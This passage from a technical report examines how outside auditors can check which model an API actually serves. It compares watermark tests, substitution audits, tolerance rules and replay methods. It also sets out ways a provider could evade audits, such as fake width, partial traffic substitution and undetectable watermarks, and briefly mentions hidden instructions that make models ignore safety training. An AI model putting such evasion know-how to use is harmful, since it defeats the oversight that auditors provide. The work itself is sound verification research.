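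The fake width defence, which adds small random columns to the last layer, defeats this check. A verifier who measured the disguised GPT-2 small would conclude that the service was running a larger model, although the weights that determine its answers had not changed. A dishonest provider could use the same trick to make a small model appear as wide as the large one it advertised.

If the random numbers are fresh on every run, she can detect the padding by repeating the same prompt. The difference between the logits from two runs contains only the fake columns' contribution and some rounding error, so several hundred repeats could reveal how many fake columns there are. A developer could prevent this by making the random numbers depend on the prompt.

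A red-green watermark can also interfere if the returned logits include it. Each new context has its own green list, so the added δs make the logits vary in directions that the model's own logits do not. For now, these problems mostly affect auditors with special access, because Cai and colleagues found no well-known provider that returned full logprobs.

### Tests and protective measures compared

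The table assumes that the protection stays the same throughout the test and that reported logprobs and logits include the red-green watermark but not the other two watermarks. The noise affects only reported logprobs or logits. "M" marks results that researchers measured, and "I" marks those inferred from how the test and the protection work.

| Test | Red-green watermark | Fixed-sampling watermark | Tournament sampling | Fresh noise | Noise fixed by prompt | Fake width |
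|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | False alarm (M) | False alarm after many repeats (I) | False alarm (I) | No effect (I) | No effect (I) | No effect (I) |
| Rank-based test | False alarm (I) | No effect (I) | No effect (I) | No effect (I) | No effect (I) | No effect (I) |
| Logprobs against a reference | False alarm (I) | No effect (I) | No effect (I) | Lost power (I) | False alarm (I) | Slightly lost power (I) |
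| Logprob tracking against the past | No effect (I) | No effect (I) | No effect (I) | Lost power (I) | No effect (I) | Slightly lost power (I) |
| Border inputs against the past | No effect (I) | No effect (I) | No effect (I) | No effect (I) | No effect (I) | Lost power (I) |
| Width check | False alarm (I) | No effect (I) | No effect (I) | Lost power (I) | Lost power (I) | False alarm (M) |

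## Telling a watermarked model from a different model without the developer's help

A failed comparison may mean that the provider has substituted a model, but a watermark, a wrong temperature or deliberate noise can produce the same result. Without the developer's help, a verifier has to identify the cause from the answers alone. The verifier can reasonably look for a watermark first, because large providers now use them openly, and conclude that the model was substituted only if the answers match a specific other model.

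### Three tests for three kinds of watermark

Gloaguen and colleagues designed a separate test for each of the three main watermark families: red-green, fixed-sampling and cache-augmented. The tests use only text, so they work on services that withhold logprobs, and they don't require a copy of the model.

The red-green test checks whether word choice depends on the last few tokens but not on earlier text. The tester asks the model to complete a sentence such as "I bought 3333" with a random word from a list of four fruits. She uses ten openings with different verbs and nine different digits, and collects 100 answers to each of the 90 combinations. If a watermark makes "peaches" green after a run of 3s, the model will choose it unusually often after 3s, whatever the verb. An unwatermarked model may also choose peaches often, but should do so about equally after 3s and after 7s.

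For each combination, the tester converts the share p of answers that say "peaches" into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). She flags combinations whose log-odds are more than 1.96 standard deviations above or below the typical value for that opening. For each digit, she counts how many openings she flagged in the same direction, and the test statistic S is the largest count minus the smallest. If she flags nine of the ten openings after 3s and none after 7s, S is 9. To get a p-value, she shuffles the 90 values 10,000 times and counts how often S is at least as large as in the original data.

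The fixed-sampling test checks whether answers repeat too soon. The tester sends "This is the story of" 1,000 times and counts the different 50-token answers. An unwatermarked model should give 1,000. A watermark with a secret list of 256 numbers allows only 256, one for each starting place in the list. The chance that all 1,000 queries miss a given place is (255/256)^1000, or about 0.02, so on average the queries miss about five places and produce about 251 different answers. With a list of 2,048 numbers, the chance of missing a place is about 0.61, and the expected number of different answers is about 791. Gloaguen and colleagues also estimated the length of the list from such counts, getting 256 to 259 for the shorter list and 1,831 to 2,107 for the longer one.

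Answers can also repeat without a watermark. A low temperature makes them more alike, although answers of slightly over 200 tokens were almost always unique even at a temperature of 0.4. A provider may also store answers and reuse them for similar prompts, as Fireworks disclosed doing when Gao and colleagues audited it. A verifier could check for reuse by rewording the prompt. A stored answer might come back word for word, while a watermarked model would normally write a new one.

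The cache test checks whether a model's choices change once the software has seen a context. The tester asks the model to repeat a random string and then pick one of two fruits. She discards the first answer, which puts the string in the cache, and collects 75 more. These should follow the model's true probabilities. She then collects another 75 with the cache empty each time, by waiting for the provider to clear it or by switching accounts. If the model picks the first fruit 40 times in one set and 60 times in the other, the p-value is about 0.001.

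On seven open models, the fixed-sampling test detected the watermark every time, at both list lengths. The cache test detected its target watermarks in 56 to 100 percent of runs, depending on the model and scheme. The red-green test was nearly perfect in most settings but missed two of eight variants on Qwen2-7B. The three tests flagged unwatermarked models in at most 10 percent of runs, at a nominal false alarm rate of 5 percent.

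Gloaguen and colleagues also ran the tests on three commercial models of the time. The table shows the p-values and the costs at GPT-4o's November 2024 prices.

| Test | Answers needed | Cost | GPT-4 | Claude 3 | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-green | About 9,000 | $2.43 | 0.998 | 0.638 | 0.683 |
| Fixed-sampling | 1,000 | $0.28 | 0.938 | 0.844 | 0.938 |
| Cache-augmented | 150 | $0.10 | 0.510 | 0.135 | 0.478 |

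None of these results is evidence of a watermark, and no developer had said that these models carried one. A later test of Gemini 1.5 Flash through its API also found no evidence of one, which is consistent with Google's statement that it was watermarking the Gemini app and website.

The red-green test can detect SynthID-Text, the scheme now in Gemini and Claude. When Gloaguen and colleagues ran the test on an open model, Gemma-7B, watermarked with this scheme, the median p-value over 100 runs was effectively zero. The string of digits had to be exactly as long as the context that the watermark hashes, because a longer string repeats the same context and SynthID-Text skips contexts it has already used. A tester who doesn't know the context length can estimate it first, which took about 5,000 extra queries for the simplest red-green watermarks.

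### The red-green test on Claude

*Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) reports the first public trial of the red-green test on a commercial model whose developer says it is watermarked. Desyatirikov ran the test on Claude Fable 5.1 in September, in ten configurations, and never detected the watermark.

A small software change would be enough to cause this. In the published code for SynthID-Text, the list of contexts already used is empty when the model starts its answer. Desyatirikov changed the code so that the list also included contexts from the prompt. The test's prompt contains the digits the model has to copy, so the modified software treated them as already used and left the next word unwatermarked. On a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, S fell from 9 to 1, the same as with no watermark, although the watermark still affected ordinary answers. Anthropic hasn't published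 these details, so it is unclear whether this explains the results on Claude.

Attempts to repair the test led to false alarms. One version described the digits instead of showing them, for example by asking for twelve copies of the digit 3. It flagged the watermarked Qwen model but also the unwatermarked one, because naming a digit in the instructions changed which fruit the model tended to choose. Another version passed its checks on Qwen, then flagged both Fable and Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had not yet watermarked.

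The final version showed the model a forty-digit number with spaces between the digits and asked it to write the number without spaces, which creates a context that isn't in the prompt. It used nine such numbers, which differed only in their last digit. On Fable, the share of answers with the favoured fruit varied by 57 percentage points depending on that digit. On the unwatermarked controls, it varied by 7 points for Haiku and 12 for Claude Sonnet 5. The main p-value for Fable was 0.0005.

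Desyatirikov still recorded the outcome as inconclusive. Fable had refused 44 percent of the requests, and the refusals depended on the last digit, which broke a rule set in advance. A different estimate of the standard deviation raised the p-value to 0.055. An unwatermarked 8-billion-parameter Qwen model also showed a 59-point variation on forty-digit numbers, so a shift as large as Fable's can occur without a watermark.

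Better evidence came after Anthropic added the watermark to the two controls. One of them then developed a shift of the same size as Fable's, for the same digits and without any refusals. An ordinary tendency of the model would have been present before the watermark was added, so the watermark is the most likely explanation.

A verifier who holds the reference weights has an advantage, because she can run the same prompts on her own unwatermarked copy. If the service has a preference that depends on the last digit and her copy doesn't, the service probably has a watermark, though it may instead be running a different model that happens to have such a preference. She learns much less from a negative result, since ten in a row were compatible with a watermark that the developer had announced.

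An auditor may also be able to weaken the watermark on some models. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that the watermark may be unreliable on six older models, including Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, when users change the temperature or related settings. An auditor who has the weights of such a model could run her copy and the served model at the same non-default temperature. If the gap between them then shrinks sharply, the watermark probably caused part of it.

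### General watermark detectors

A verifier who doesn't know which scheme to look for can use Water-Probe, a more general test from *Can Watermarked LLMs be Identified by Users via Crafted Prompts?* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2024). It relies on the idea that a watermark key should affect the answers to two similar questions in a similar way.

Suppose a tester asks a model to write "abcd" and then name a country with a large population. She repeats this many times, then does the same with "efgh". If "India" is more common after "abcd", the cause could be chance or a watermark that hashes the preceding letters. She then tries both prefixes with a reworded question. A watermark should favour "India" after "abcd" again, while a chance difference should disappear. Water-Probe measures how similar the shifts in answer frequencies are between the two questions, with 0 meaning unrelated and 1 meaning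 identical.

Fixed-sampling watermarks don't depend on preceding words, so detecting them requires a second version of the test. The model first writes a random letter, number and animal, then answers the question. Responses that begin with the same letter, number and animal probably started from the same place in the secret list, so the tester groups them.

With 10,000 samples, the second version gave average similarities of 0.25 to 0.81 for eight watermarks. Nine unwatermarked models scored between −0.01 and 0.09. The first version needs only about 1,000 samples but can't detect fixed-sampling watermarks. Neither version works if the green list is the same everywhere, because then there is only one key to observe. The tests did not include SynthID-Text. Liu and colleagues also had to assume that writing "abcd" has little effect on the answer, and an assumption of this kind failed in Desyatirikov's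 experiments.

*Rethinking LLM Watermark Detection in Black-Box Settings* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related problem of how a third-party auditor can tell whether a particular text is watermarked without using the key. With its detector, TTP-Detect, the auditor generates 16 watermarked and 16 unwatermarked texts from the same opening. The auditor then uses a small language model, trained on earlier examples of both, to check which group the suspect text resembles more.

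The detector's AUC was at least 0.99 for the standard red-green watermark and between 0.90 and 0.96 for SynthID-Text. In its worst test on SynthID-Text, it wrongly flagged 21.5 percent of unwatermarked texts. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the detector is weaker on schemes designed to limit distortion, which include the ones large companies use.

The auditor also needs the developer to provide a switch for turning the watermark on and off. Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text* states that Claude's users have no such switch. A verifier with the reference weights could generate unwatermarked texts herself, but she would need the key to generate watermarked ones. TTP-Detect therefore requires the developer's cooperation for a closed service.

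### What the size of the gap reveals

There is some evidence that a large gap between the service and the reference may point to a different model. Gao and colleagues compared 13 models using the maximum mean discrepancy test with character-by-character comparisons. For nearly every swap, the test had a detection rate of 100 percent, and swaps were much easier to detect than watermarks or compression.

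The exceptions were swaps within the Llama family. The test distinguished Llama-3.1 8B from the 70B version only 75 percent of the time, and Llama-3 8B from Llama-3.1 8B 76 percent of the time. Models from the same family generally had more similar outputs than models of the same size from different families. This is a problem for verifiers, because a smaller model from the same family is an obvious choice for a provider that wants to save money without customers noticing.

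A service can also show a large gap without serving a different model. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was 0.03 from the reference on this measure. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from another company, was also 0.03 from it, while Phi-3 Mini and OLMo 7B were 0.04 away. The matching distances don't suggest that Perplexity was serving GPT-3.5 Turbo, because two sets of answers can be equally far from the reference and still differ from each other. If Perplexity had been serving GPT-3.5 Turbo, the distance between its answers and that model's would have been about zero.

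The published samples suggest a simpler explanation, which is a low sampling temperature. When given a fragment about a book of interviews, Perplexity produced three continuations that all named the same publisher and year, while those from the reference varied. Running the original weights at a low temperature would have this effect, although a different model could too.

Distance alone can't identify the cause of a discrepancy. In the "The bridge is" example, the watermark produced a discrepancy of 0.09. Running the reference unwatermarked at a temperature of 0.43 would also produce a discrepancy of 0.09, with probabilities of about 90, 9 and 1 percent instead of 67, 24 and 9. A substitute model could easily be that far away too.

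The direction of the change over many prompts is more informative. A lower temperature always favours the tokens that were already most likely, while a red-green watermark favours different tokens depending on the preceding ones. A substitute model may show neither pattern, but the absence of both is weak evidence of substitution, since other watermarks and deliberate noise may not show them either.

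### Matching a specific other model

The best outside evidence that a model has been substituted is a match between the served answers and those of a particular other model. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, used this standard to study shadow APIs, unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the developers don't sell it. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers and audited eight models on each of three popular ones.

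Zhang and colleagues mainly use LLMmap, which sends a service a fixed set of questions and finds the closest match to its answers in a database of known models. They treat lower accuracy, unusual delays or a failed distribution test as evidence that a service behaves differently from the official one, but not as evidence of why. They infer substitution only when LLMmap matches the service to a specific other model, and even then they say the match supports the conclusion without proving it.

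Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched the wrong model. Three more matched the right model but were unusually far from it. To check the method, Zhang and colleagues set up six endpoints of their own, three serving the claimed model and three serving substitutes. LLMmap wrongly flagged correct endpoints in 3 percent of trials and missed substitutes in 5 percent, while Model Equality Testing missed them in 19 percent. With a 3 percent false alarm rate, 24 correct endpoints would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so chance false alarms can't explain the eleven mismatches.

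The matches vary in strength. The model that one service offered as GPT-4o-mini matched Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Its score on a hard mathematics competition also fell sharply, as expected from a swap, because Qwen2.5-7B scores 3.3 percent there and GPT-4o-mini scores 14.4 percent. The two models score 42.9 and 44.6 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions, so a verifier who used only those questions could easily miss the substitution.

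The evidence on GPT-5 is weaker. At two services, the model offered as GPT-5 most closely matched GLM-4-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters. But the distances were 20.9 and 23.5, compared with 13.1 between the official GPT-5 and its own database entry. The services' scores in the mathematics competition were also only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official ones, which seems implausible for such a small model. LLMmap always returns the nearest entry, even if the real model isn't in its database, so these services may have run a different model. Although the audit gives good reason to doubt that they served the official GPT-5, it provides little evidence that they served GLM-4-9B.

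In some of the other mismatches, the service substituted a larger or newer model for the advertised one. One service's GPT-5-mini matched GPT-5, and two services' Gemini 2.0 Flash matched Gemini 2.5 Flash. A researcher who named the advertised model in a paper would still be reporting results for a different one.

A correct match doesn't guarantee the right behaviour either. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched its own entry at all three services, yet it answered about 37 percent of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84 percent through the official interface. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services had reduced or disabled its reasoning to save money, which would change settings that matter to users without changing the weights.

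The audit covered only three of the 17 services, between September and December 2025, and such services often switch models. Zhang and colleagues also didn't test how a watermark affects LLMmap. A watermark should usually move answers away from every model in the database rather than towards a particular one, so a close match to another model would still be evidence that a different model is being served. A greater distance from the correct model would be much weaker evidence, because a watermark alone could cause it.

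A verifier with the reference weights can build a set of candidates that is more useful than a general database. She can compress her copy to 8 and 4 bits, add smaller models from the same family, and compare the service's answers with each. If the answers match the 4-bit version and clearly differ from the full one, she has positive evidence of compression. LLMmap, with its standard questions, might return only the name of the original model.

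### A watermark on a substituted model

A watermark could explain why a served model's outputs differ from those expected, but detecting one barely changes the odds of substitution if the provider would watermark a substitute too. Providers are now likely to do so, because Anthropic and several other major providers are adding watermarks to comply with the EU AI Act.

Recognising a provider's watermark may not identify the model either. After Anthropic watermarked its older models, one of them favoured the same words after the same digits as Fable did, which suggests that the two models share a key. If so, the watermark could help show that a text came from Claude, but not which Claude model wrote it.

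Compression is especially hard to detect under a watermark. The service's answers would differ from those of every candidate the verifier had built, including the full model, mainly because of the watermark. To find the closest candidate, she would have to compare large, nearly equal gaps without knowing the watermark's green lists.

Irregular noise meant only to spoil a copy is harder to diagnose than a watermark because it doesn't have to leave a pattern that its owner can find again. If a developer distorts answers for accounts it finds suspicious and keeps the method secret, the verifier has nothing specific to test for. The distorted answers may not match any known model, but neither would the answers of an unreleased substitute. She can report that the service differs from the reference and that she found no explanation, but this evidence doesn't justify accusing the developer of substitution.

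### Watermarks designed to escape detection

Testing for a watermark first may fail because developers could use one that no outsider can detect. Christ, Gunn and Zamir proposed such a scheme and proved that it is undetectable without the key. The software writes ordinary text until its choices have been unpredictable enough, then uses that text to seed the watermark. Most watermark tests rely on repeating the same seed, which a tester can't easily make this scheme do.

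A watermark of this kind would make the first step fail, but it wouldn't cause the problem that step is meant to solve. If nobody without the key can distinguish watermarked answers from ordinary ones, the verifier can't do so by comparing answers with her reference, so a failed comparison must have another cause.

A watermark causes trouble when it is hidden from watermark tests but still affects ordinary answers. The modified SynthID-Text in Desyatirikov's experiment escaped the red-green test, so it could make the model look like a different one without the test revealing the watermark as the cause. Switching a watermark off from time to time hides it less well. Gloaguen and colleagues disabled a red-green watermark on every second query, and their test still detected it.

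The undetectable scheme lacked experimental validation when the researchers reviewed it, and evaluations suggested that it would generate text too slowly for practical use. They tried a simpler compromise that applies a watermark only when the preceding words were unpredictable enough. Raising this threshold hid the watermark from their test but also made it harder for the owner to detect.

Liu and colleagues found a similar trade-off with a design called Water-Bag, which picks a key at random for each answer. Each key has an opposite that cancels its effect on average, so the design should cause fewer false alarms in a comparison with the reference. With eight keys, the similarity measured by Water-Probe fell from 0.32 to 0.07, about the same as for an unwatermarked model. But the owner's detector became less reliable on paraphrased text. Its F1 score, which combines missed and false detections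 and is 1 for a perfect detector, fell from 0.84 to 0.70.

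## How much deviation to allow, and what an allowance can hide

A verifier who accepts watermarks and other protective changes can't fail a service for every difference she detects. She can instead set a tolerance and pass any service whose outputs stay within a set distance of the reference. Or she can use a list of the exact configurations the provider may serve, and fail the service only if its outputs differ from every one of them. A tolerance requires less from the developer, but a provider could serve a different model for part of the traffic and still pass.

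### What a tolerance lets through

Suppose a provider answers a share s of requests with a substitute and the rest with the reference model. Let P(A) be the probability that the reference gives an answer of some kind A, such as one that begins with "safe", and let R(A) be the substitute's probability. The served probability is (1 − s)·P(A) + s·R(A), so the gap from the reference is:

P(A) − [(1 − s)·P(A) + s·R(A)] = s·[P(A) − R(A)]

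The total variation distance between two models is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of outputs. If a provider sends a share s of its traffic to a substitute model at distance d from the reference, every such difference is multiplied by s, so the service as a whole is at distance sd from the reference. With a tolerance of τ, the provider can substitute up to τ/d of its traffic. If the tolerance is 0.05 and the models are 0.5 apart, that is 10 percent. Under the same tolerance, a compressed copy only 0.05 from the original could replace it completely.

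Yet a tolerance of 0.05 is far too small for a typical red-green watermark. If the green tokens have a total probability of L, the watermark raises it to L·e^δ/(1 − L + L·e^δ), and that rise is the total variation distance for the next token. It is largest when L is 1/(1 + e^(δ/2)), where it equals:

(e^(δ/2) − 1)/(e^(δ/2) + 1)

The table shows this distance for several watermark strengths. A tolerance must be at least this large to always pass the watermark, and the last column shows how much traffic a provider could then move to a model 0.5 away.

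| δ | Largest distance for one token | Traffic a provider could substitute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 25% |
| 1 | 0.24 | 49% |
| 2 | 0.46 | 92% |
| 2.5 | 0.55 | 100% |

A provider could use up this allowance without watermarking anything. The verifier could set a lower tolerance for the average over many prompts, since the watermark rarely produces its largest shift. But the two models will also agree more closely on many of those prompts, so the lower tolerance may hide just as much.

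A tolerance also has to specify how much text it covers. Suppose one model picks the first of two words 50 percent of the time and another picks it 55 percent of the time, independently at each position. The distance between them is 0.05 for one word but about 0.38 for a hundred words.

Sampling error widens the allowance further. In the earlier example, the reference model continues "The bridge is" with "safe" 67 percent of the time. If the verifier tolerates a drop of 5 percentage points and wants a false alarm rate of 5 percent, she can fail a service only if she measures a drop of about 9 points with 400 answers, or just under 6 points with 10,000. More data only brings this effective limit closer to the stated 5 points, whereas under the strict test for equality, any honest developer with a fixed watermark would eventually fail as the data grew.

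The choice of distance matters too. The MMD that Gao and colleagues use is a squared distance, so if a provider sends a share s of requests to another model, the MMD from the original model is s² times the MMD between the two models, instead of s times. They estimate an MMD of 0.04 between Llama-3 8B and OLMo 7B. If a verifier tolerates an MMD of 0.01, a provider could send half of all requests to OLMo instead of Llama and stay within the limit, though the numbers might suggest only a quarter.

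### Detecting and measuring mixed traffic

Cai and colleagues ran the MMD test on mixed traffic. They took answers from two 70-billion-parameter Llama models and replaced a varying share with answers from 8-bit compressed versions. When 20 percent of the answers came from the compressed model, the test flagged the mixture about 5 percent of the time, which is how often it would flag an honest provider. The test's power falls quickly because it uses a squared distance, so a 20 percent share produces only 4 percent of the squared MMD that full substitution would.

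Zhu and colleagues reported averages for their rank-based test across substituted shares from zero to 100 percent, and each average can be converted into a rough threshold. A test that always detected substitution above some share and never below it would average 1 minus that share. By this conversion, the 39 percent average for 4-bit Gemma corresponds to a threshold of about 61 percent of traffic. On programming prompts the average was only 14 percent, so the choice of prompts can matter as much as the choice of test.

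Hidden instructions were much easier to detect. Zhu and colleagues added instructions designed to make two models ignore their safety training. With only a hundred calls to the service, the test's average power was between 86 and 90 percent, which corresponds to a threshold of roughly 10 to 14 percent of traffic.

A verifier can also estimate the substituted share directly. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, developed a method for auditing relays, which are companies that resell access to other developers' models. The auditor asks a model to choose from a short list of options, such as numbers or colours, and repeats the question many times. Models have different favourites, so the frequencies over five such questions serve as a fingerprint. The auditor collects fingerprints for the advertised model and for each plausible substitute. She then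 finds the substitute s and share π that make the relay's answers most likely, by maximising:

Σ n(z)·log[(1 − π)·p₀(z) + π·p_s(z)]

Here n(z) is how often the relay gave answer z, p₀(z) is the advertised model's frequency for that answer, and p_s(z) is the substitute's. The sum runs over every answer to every question.

Miao and colleagues simulated this for all 240 ordered pairs of 16 models. In the hardest case they showed, a true share of one half, the typical error was about 6 percentage points with 50 answers per question and 3 points with 200. With 500 answers, it was below 2 points at every share they showed. At their reported prices for four models, 200 answers to each of the five questions would cost about 1 to 19 cents.

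These are good results for swaps between different models, but the 16 models included no compressed copies of one another. The simulations also drew answers from stored fingerprints and gave every request the same chance of reaching the substitute. A live service might use a substitute only when it is busy, so an auditor would have to spread requests over the day to get a representative estimate.

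*KBF* (2026) describes a similar estimate that uses obscure facts instead of favourite numbers. The method selects questions near the limit of a model's knowledge that the model answers consistently, even if wrongly. The pass rule depends on how much the reference varies when the auditor compares it with itself, which is a sensible way to set a tolerance for ordinary variation. Red-green watermarks have little effect when a model is nearly certain of its next word, so consistent answers should be less sensitive to them than a choice between colours.

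A watermark could badly distort an estimate, based on models' favourite answers, of how much traffic goes to a substitute. Suppose the reference model continues "The bridge is" with "safe", "stable" and "sound" 67, 24 and 9 percent of the time, while a possible substitute does so 17, 74 and 9 percent of the time. With a watermark, the reference's figures become 47, 47 and 6 percent. If the auditor has fingerprints only for the unwatermarked reference and the substitute, the best-fitting mixture assigns slightly over 40 percent of traffic to the substitute, even though the provider has substituted nothing.

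### A list of permitted configurations

When Gao and colleagues audited commercial Llama services, they used a short permitted list. Meta's published weights can run at full 32-bit precision or at 16-bit precision, and they considered both acceptable. They compared each service with samples from each version, which gave two p-values, p₁ and p₂. With a false alarm rate of α, the rule was:

fail the service only if p₁ < α and p₂ < α

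This rule needs no correction for running two tests. Suppose an honest provider serves the 32-bit version. The service can fail only if p₁ falls below α, which happens with probability at most α. The requirement on p₂ can only make failure less likely. The same argument applies if the provider serves the 16-bit version, and it works for a list of any length.

When failing any one of several tests is enough to fail a service, the tester must lower the false alarm rate allowed on each test. For the smaller Llama models, Gao and colleagues tested three sets of prompts and failed a service that differed on any one of them. Each extra set gave an honest provider another chance to fail, so they divided the 1 percent false alarm rate by three.

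A longer list reduces the test's power, because a substitute fails only if the test distinguishes it from every entry. If each of two comparisons catches it 80 percent of the time, both catch it between 60 and 80 percent of the time, depending on how often they miss the same samples. With five entries and 95 percent power for each, the range is 75 to 95 percent. The upper limit is the test's power against the entry most similar to the substitute. Adding the 16-bit version probably reduced power only slightly, because the test could barely distinguish it from the 32-bit version. Adding an 8-bit version would make 8-bit compression acceptable and could make 4-bit compression harder to catch.

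The advantage of a list is that it allows extra deviation only around configurations the verifier has approved. A tolerance wide enough for a watermark also admits every other change of the same size, including harmful ones. A secret instruction to ignore safety training might move the outputs no further than a watermark does, and the verifier could not tell the two apart from the distance alone.

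The entries have to specify settings as well as weights. Miao and colleagues tested four models under 26 changes of settings, such as a different temperature, a neutral system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text) or a request for a particular answer format. They kept the models themselves the same and used 50 answers per question in each audit. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69 percent of the time under the changes they classed as minor, but some of these changes made the other three models fail often. DeepSeek Flash passed at most 1 percent of the time under any of the moderate changes. GPT-6 Sol never passed under the large changes, while Claude and DeepSeek always passed under a few of them. The size of a change therefore doesn't reliably predict whether a test will detect it.

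An honest provider can also fail the check by mixing permitted configurations. If half of its servers use 16-bit precision and half use 32-bit, its combined outputs match neither configuration exactly, and a large enough sample would reveal the difference. The effect is small here, but it would be large if the provider watermarked only half of its answers. The verifier can allow such mixtures by estimating the share of outputs that comes from each permitted configuration, as Miao and colleagues do for substitute models.

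The same approach works for a declared fallback. A provider might state that it sends up to 10 percent of requests to a smaller model when demand is high. The auditor then knows both models and only has to estimate the share of requests sent to the smaller one. If that estimate has an error of about 3 percentage points, a result of 12 percent would be consistent with the stated limit, while 20 percent would be strong evidence that the provider exceeded it.

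### Adding a declared watermark

If a developer declares a watermark, the verifier can add the reference model with that watermark to the list. She then fails the service only if its answers differ from both the plain and the watermarked reference. This restores most of the test's ability to detect compression, because she can now compare a watermarked service with a watermarked reference. The test still misses the compression it missed before, such as 8-bit Gemma.

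Building this entry requires the watermark's key as well as its type and strength. With a δ of 1, "stable" becomes more likely after "The bridge is" if the key makes it green and the other words red, and less likely if the colours are reversed. Without the key, the verifier would have to accept every pattern that some key could produce, which again allows much of the deviation that a tolerance would.

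She can generate the samples on her own copy of the model if she has the key, the watermarking software and its other settings. These settings include how many preceding tokens the software hashes, whether it adds δ before or after applying the temperature, and how it treats repeated contexts. If the developer changes the key, she has to generate new samples. The key would also let her replay individual answers, which is a stricter check than comparing distributions.

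A developer who won't share the key could provide samples from the watermarked model instead. But the verifier then has to know which weights produced them, because a compressed service would match samples generated with the same compressed model. To avoid this problem, the verifier could watch the developer load the reference weights and generate answers to prompts that the verifier chooses on the spot.

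Auditing a relay is easier. Miao and colleagues mostly take their reference samples from the developer's official service. If the developer watermarks that service, the samples already contain the watermark, and a relay that forwards requests honestly should match them without anyone disclosing a key. This works only if the auditor trusts the official service, so it can't show whether the developer itself is serving the model that an evaluator reviewed.

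A verifier who sends each prompt only once can compare the service with the unwatermarked reference model, so she usually needs no allowance for fixed-sampling or tournament watermarks.

### When the test itself triggers a defence

A permitted list depends on the service treating the verifier's queries like everyone else's. Triggered defences break this assumption because they distort answers only when a query or an account looks suspicious. Suppose a defence replaces the answers to 60 percent of a verifier's probes but to only 0.5 percent of ordinary queries. By the mixture calculation, the verifier could measure a distance of up to 0.6 from the reference, while the distance for ordinary customers would be at most 0.005. An honest developer would fail a check with almost any reasonable tolerance, even though its customers hardly ever receive a distorted answer.

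Unusual inputs are one likely trigger. They set off adaptive misinformation, a defence by Kariyappa and Qureshi, who make such inputs stand out more by also training the classifier to spread its probabilities evenly on unrelated images. The data trust's test inputs would set it off too, because the unusual qualities that make them good at telling models apart also make them look like a copier's inputs.

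Repeated queries can also trigger a defence. Kariyappa and Qureshi describe earlier systems that measure the distance between a user's successive queries, on the theory that people copying a model send closely related ones. If a verifier sends the same prompt fifty times, that distance is zero. Building one of Miao and colleagues' reference fingerprints takes 5,000 requests with only five different prompts, which could trigger a defence in the official service and distort the reference.

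Ordinary queries can also trigger a defence. QUEEN, by Chen and colleagues, reacts once a user has sent enough typical examples of a category. Chen and colleagues observed that copiers tend to cover all the categories, more broadly than normal users do. A careful auditor would also want broad coverage with typical examples, so her audit could trigger QUEEN.

These designs come from research on image classifiers, and their thresholds may not suit chatbots. The general conflict between protecting a model and checking it still applies to chatbots, because good tests and good copying attacks are both designed to get as much information as possible from each query.

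The way a test combines its results can make the problem worse. Miao and colleagues use a method that gives great weight to the smallest p-value, so that one informative question can reveal a substitute that resembles the reference on most others. If four questions give p-values of 0.5 and the fifth gives 0.0001, the combined p-value is about 0.0005. But if a defence distorts the answers to just one of the five questions, an honest developer fails the test as decisively as a substitute would.

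### Ordinary prompts, unannounced accounts and exemptions

The simplest remedy is to send prompts that resemble ordinary use, as the rank-based test does. But that test needs a local copy of the reference model and rarely detects 8-bit compression. Zhu and colleagues also haven't tested it against a provider that knows the method. Ordinary prompts reduce accidental triggering, but the provider may still treat the audit differently from other traffic.

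An auditor could open several normal paid accounts without telling the developer and send a modest number of prompts through each, which would keep her below thresholds that depend on an account's history. However, people trying to copy a model also spread their queries over many accounts, so the developer might flag hers for that reason. Opening them under false names could also break the terms of service. She would do better to get the developer's written consent in advance to use ordinary accounts without saying which ones.

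An exemption removes the false alarms completely, because the developer switches off its defences for the auditor's account. It also lets the developer identify the auditor's requests. Miao and colleagues warn that if a relay treats such requests differently, the share answered by a substitute model can differ between audited and ordinary traffic. Even if the developer is honest, the auditor tests a version of the service that customers don't receive.

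Written terms can limit how much an exemption hides. They should name the defences that the exemption switches off, require the same weights, settings and routing as for ordinary requests, and cap the share of ordinary answers that those defences may alter. A cap of 0.5 percent would keep the ordinary service within 0.005 total variation distance of its undistorted form. That is a small shift compared with the effect of most watermarks and would be easy to accept. The auditor can't check the cap from an exempt account, so they would need records of when the defences acted, or a random sample of ordinary traffic with personal details removed.

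She can also send the same ordinary prompts through the exempt account and the unannounced ones, then compare the answers with a two-sample test, which requires no reference model. If the exempt account matches the permitted list and the unannounced accounts match the exempt one, she has fairly good evidence about what customers receive. If the accounts differ, either a defence has acted on the unannounced accounts or the provider is routing the two kinds of traffic differently, and the developer's records should show which.

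Unusual inputs are best sent through the exempt account, where they won't trigger a defence. A match there shows that the reference model is available through that account, but evidence that everyone else gets the same model has to come from the ordinary prompts.

Developers could avoid much of this conflict by using defences that don't change the model's answers. Chen and colleagues mention an earlier proposal that makes users solve computing puzzles, which take longer as the number of queries grows. An auditor would have to spend more computing time on each answer, but the answers would still follow the distribution that ordinary customers receive.

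## Replaying outputs with the developer's keys, seeds and noise settings

A verifier who knows the watermark key can add the watermarked model to her list of permitted configurations, but she still has to collect many answers and compare two distributions. If the developer also gives her the seed behind each answer, she can check answers one token at a time. Chan and colleagues suggested asking developers for their noise and watermark methods but did not describe how a verifier would use them. The most direct way is to replay outputs using the weights, key, noise generator and seed. The protective change is then part of the specification, which leaves an honest service almost no freedom in its output.

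### Token-DiFR

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, introduced a replay method called Token-DiFR, short for token divergence from reference. It builds on the Gumbel-max trick, which most modern inference software uses to pick tokens, including the open-source package vLLM. For each token i, the software draws a random number u(i) between 0 and 1 and converts it to Gumbel noise, g(i) = −ln(−ln u(i)). It then picks the token with the largest total:

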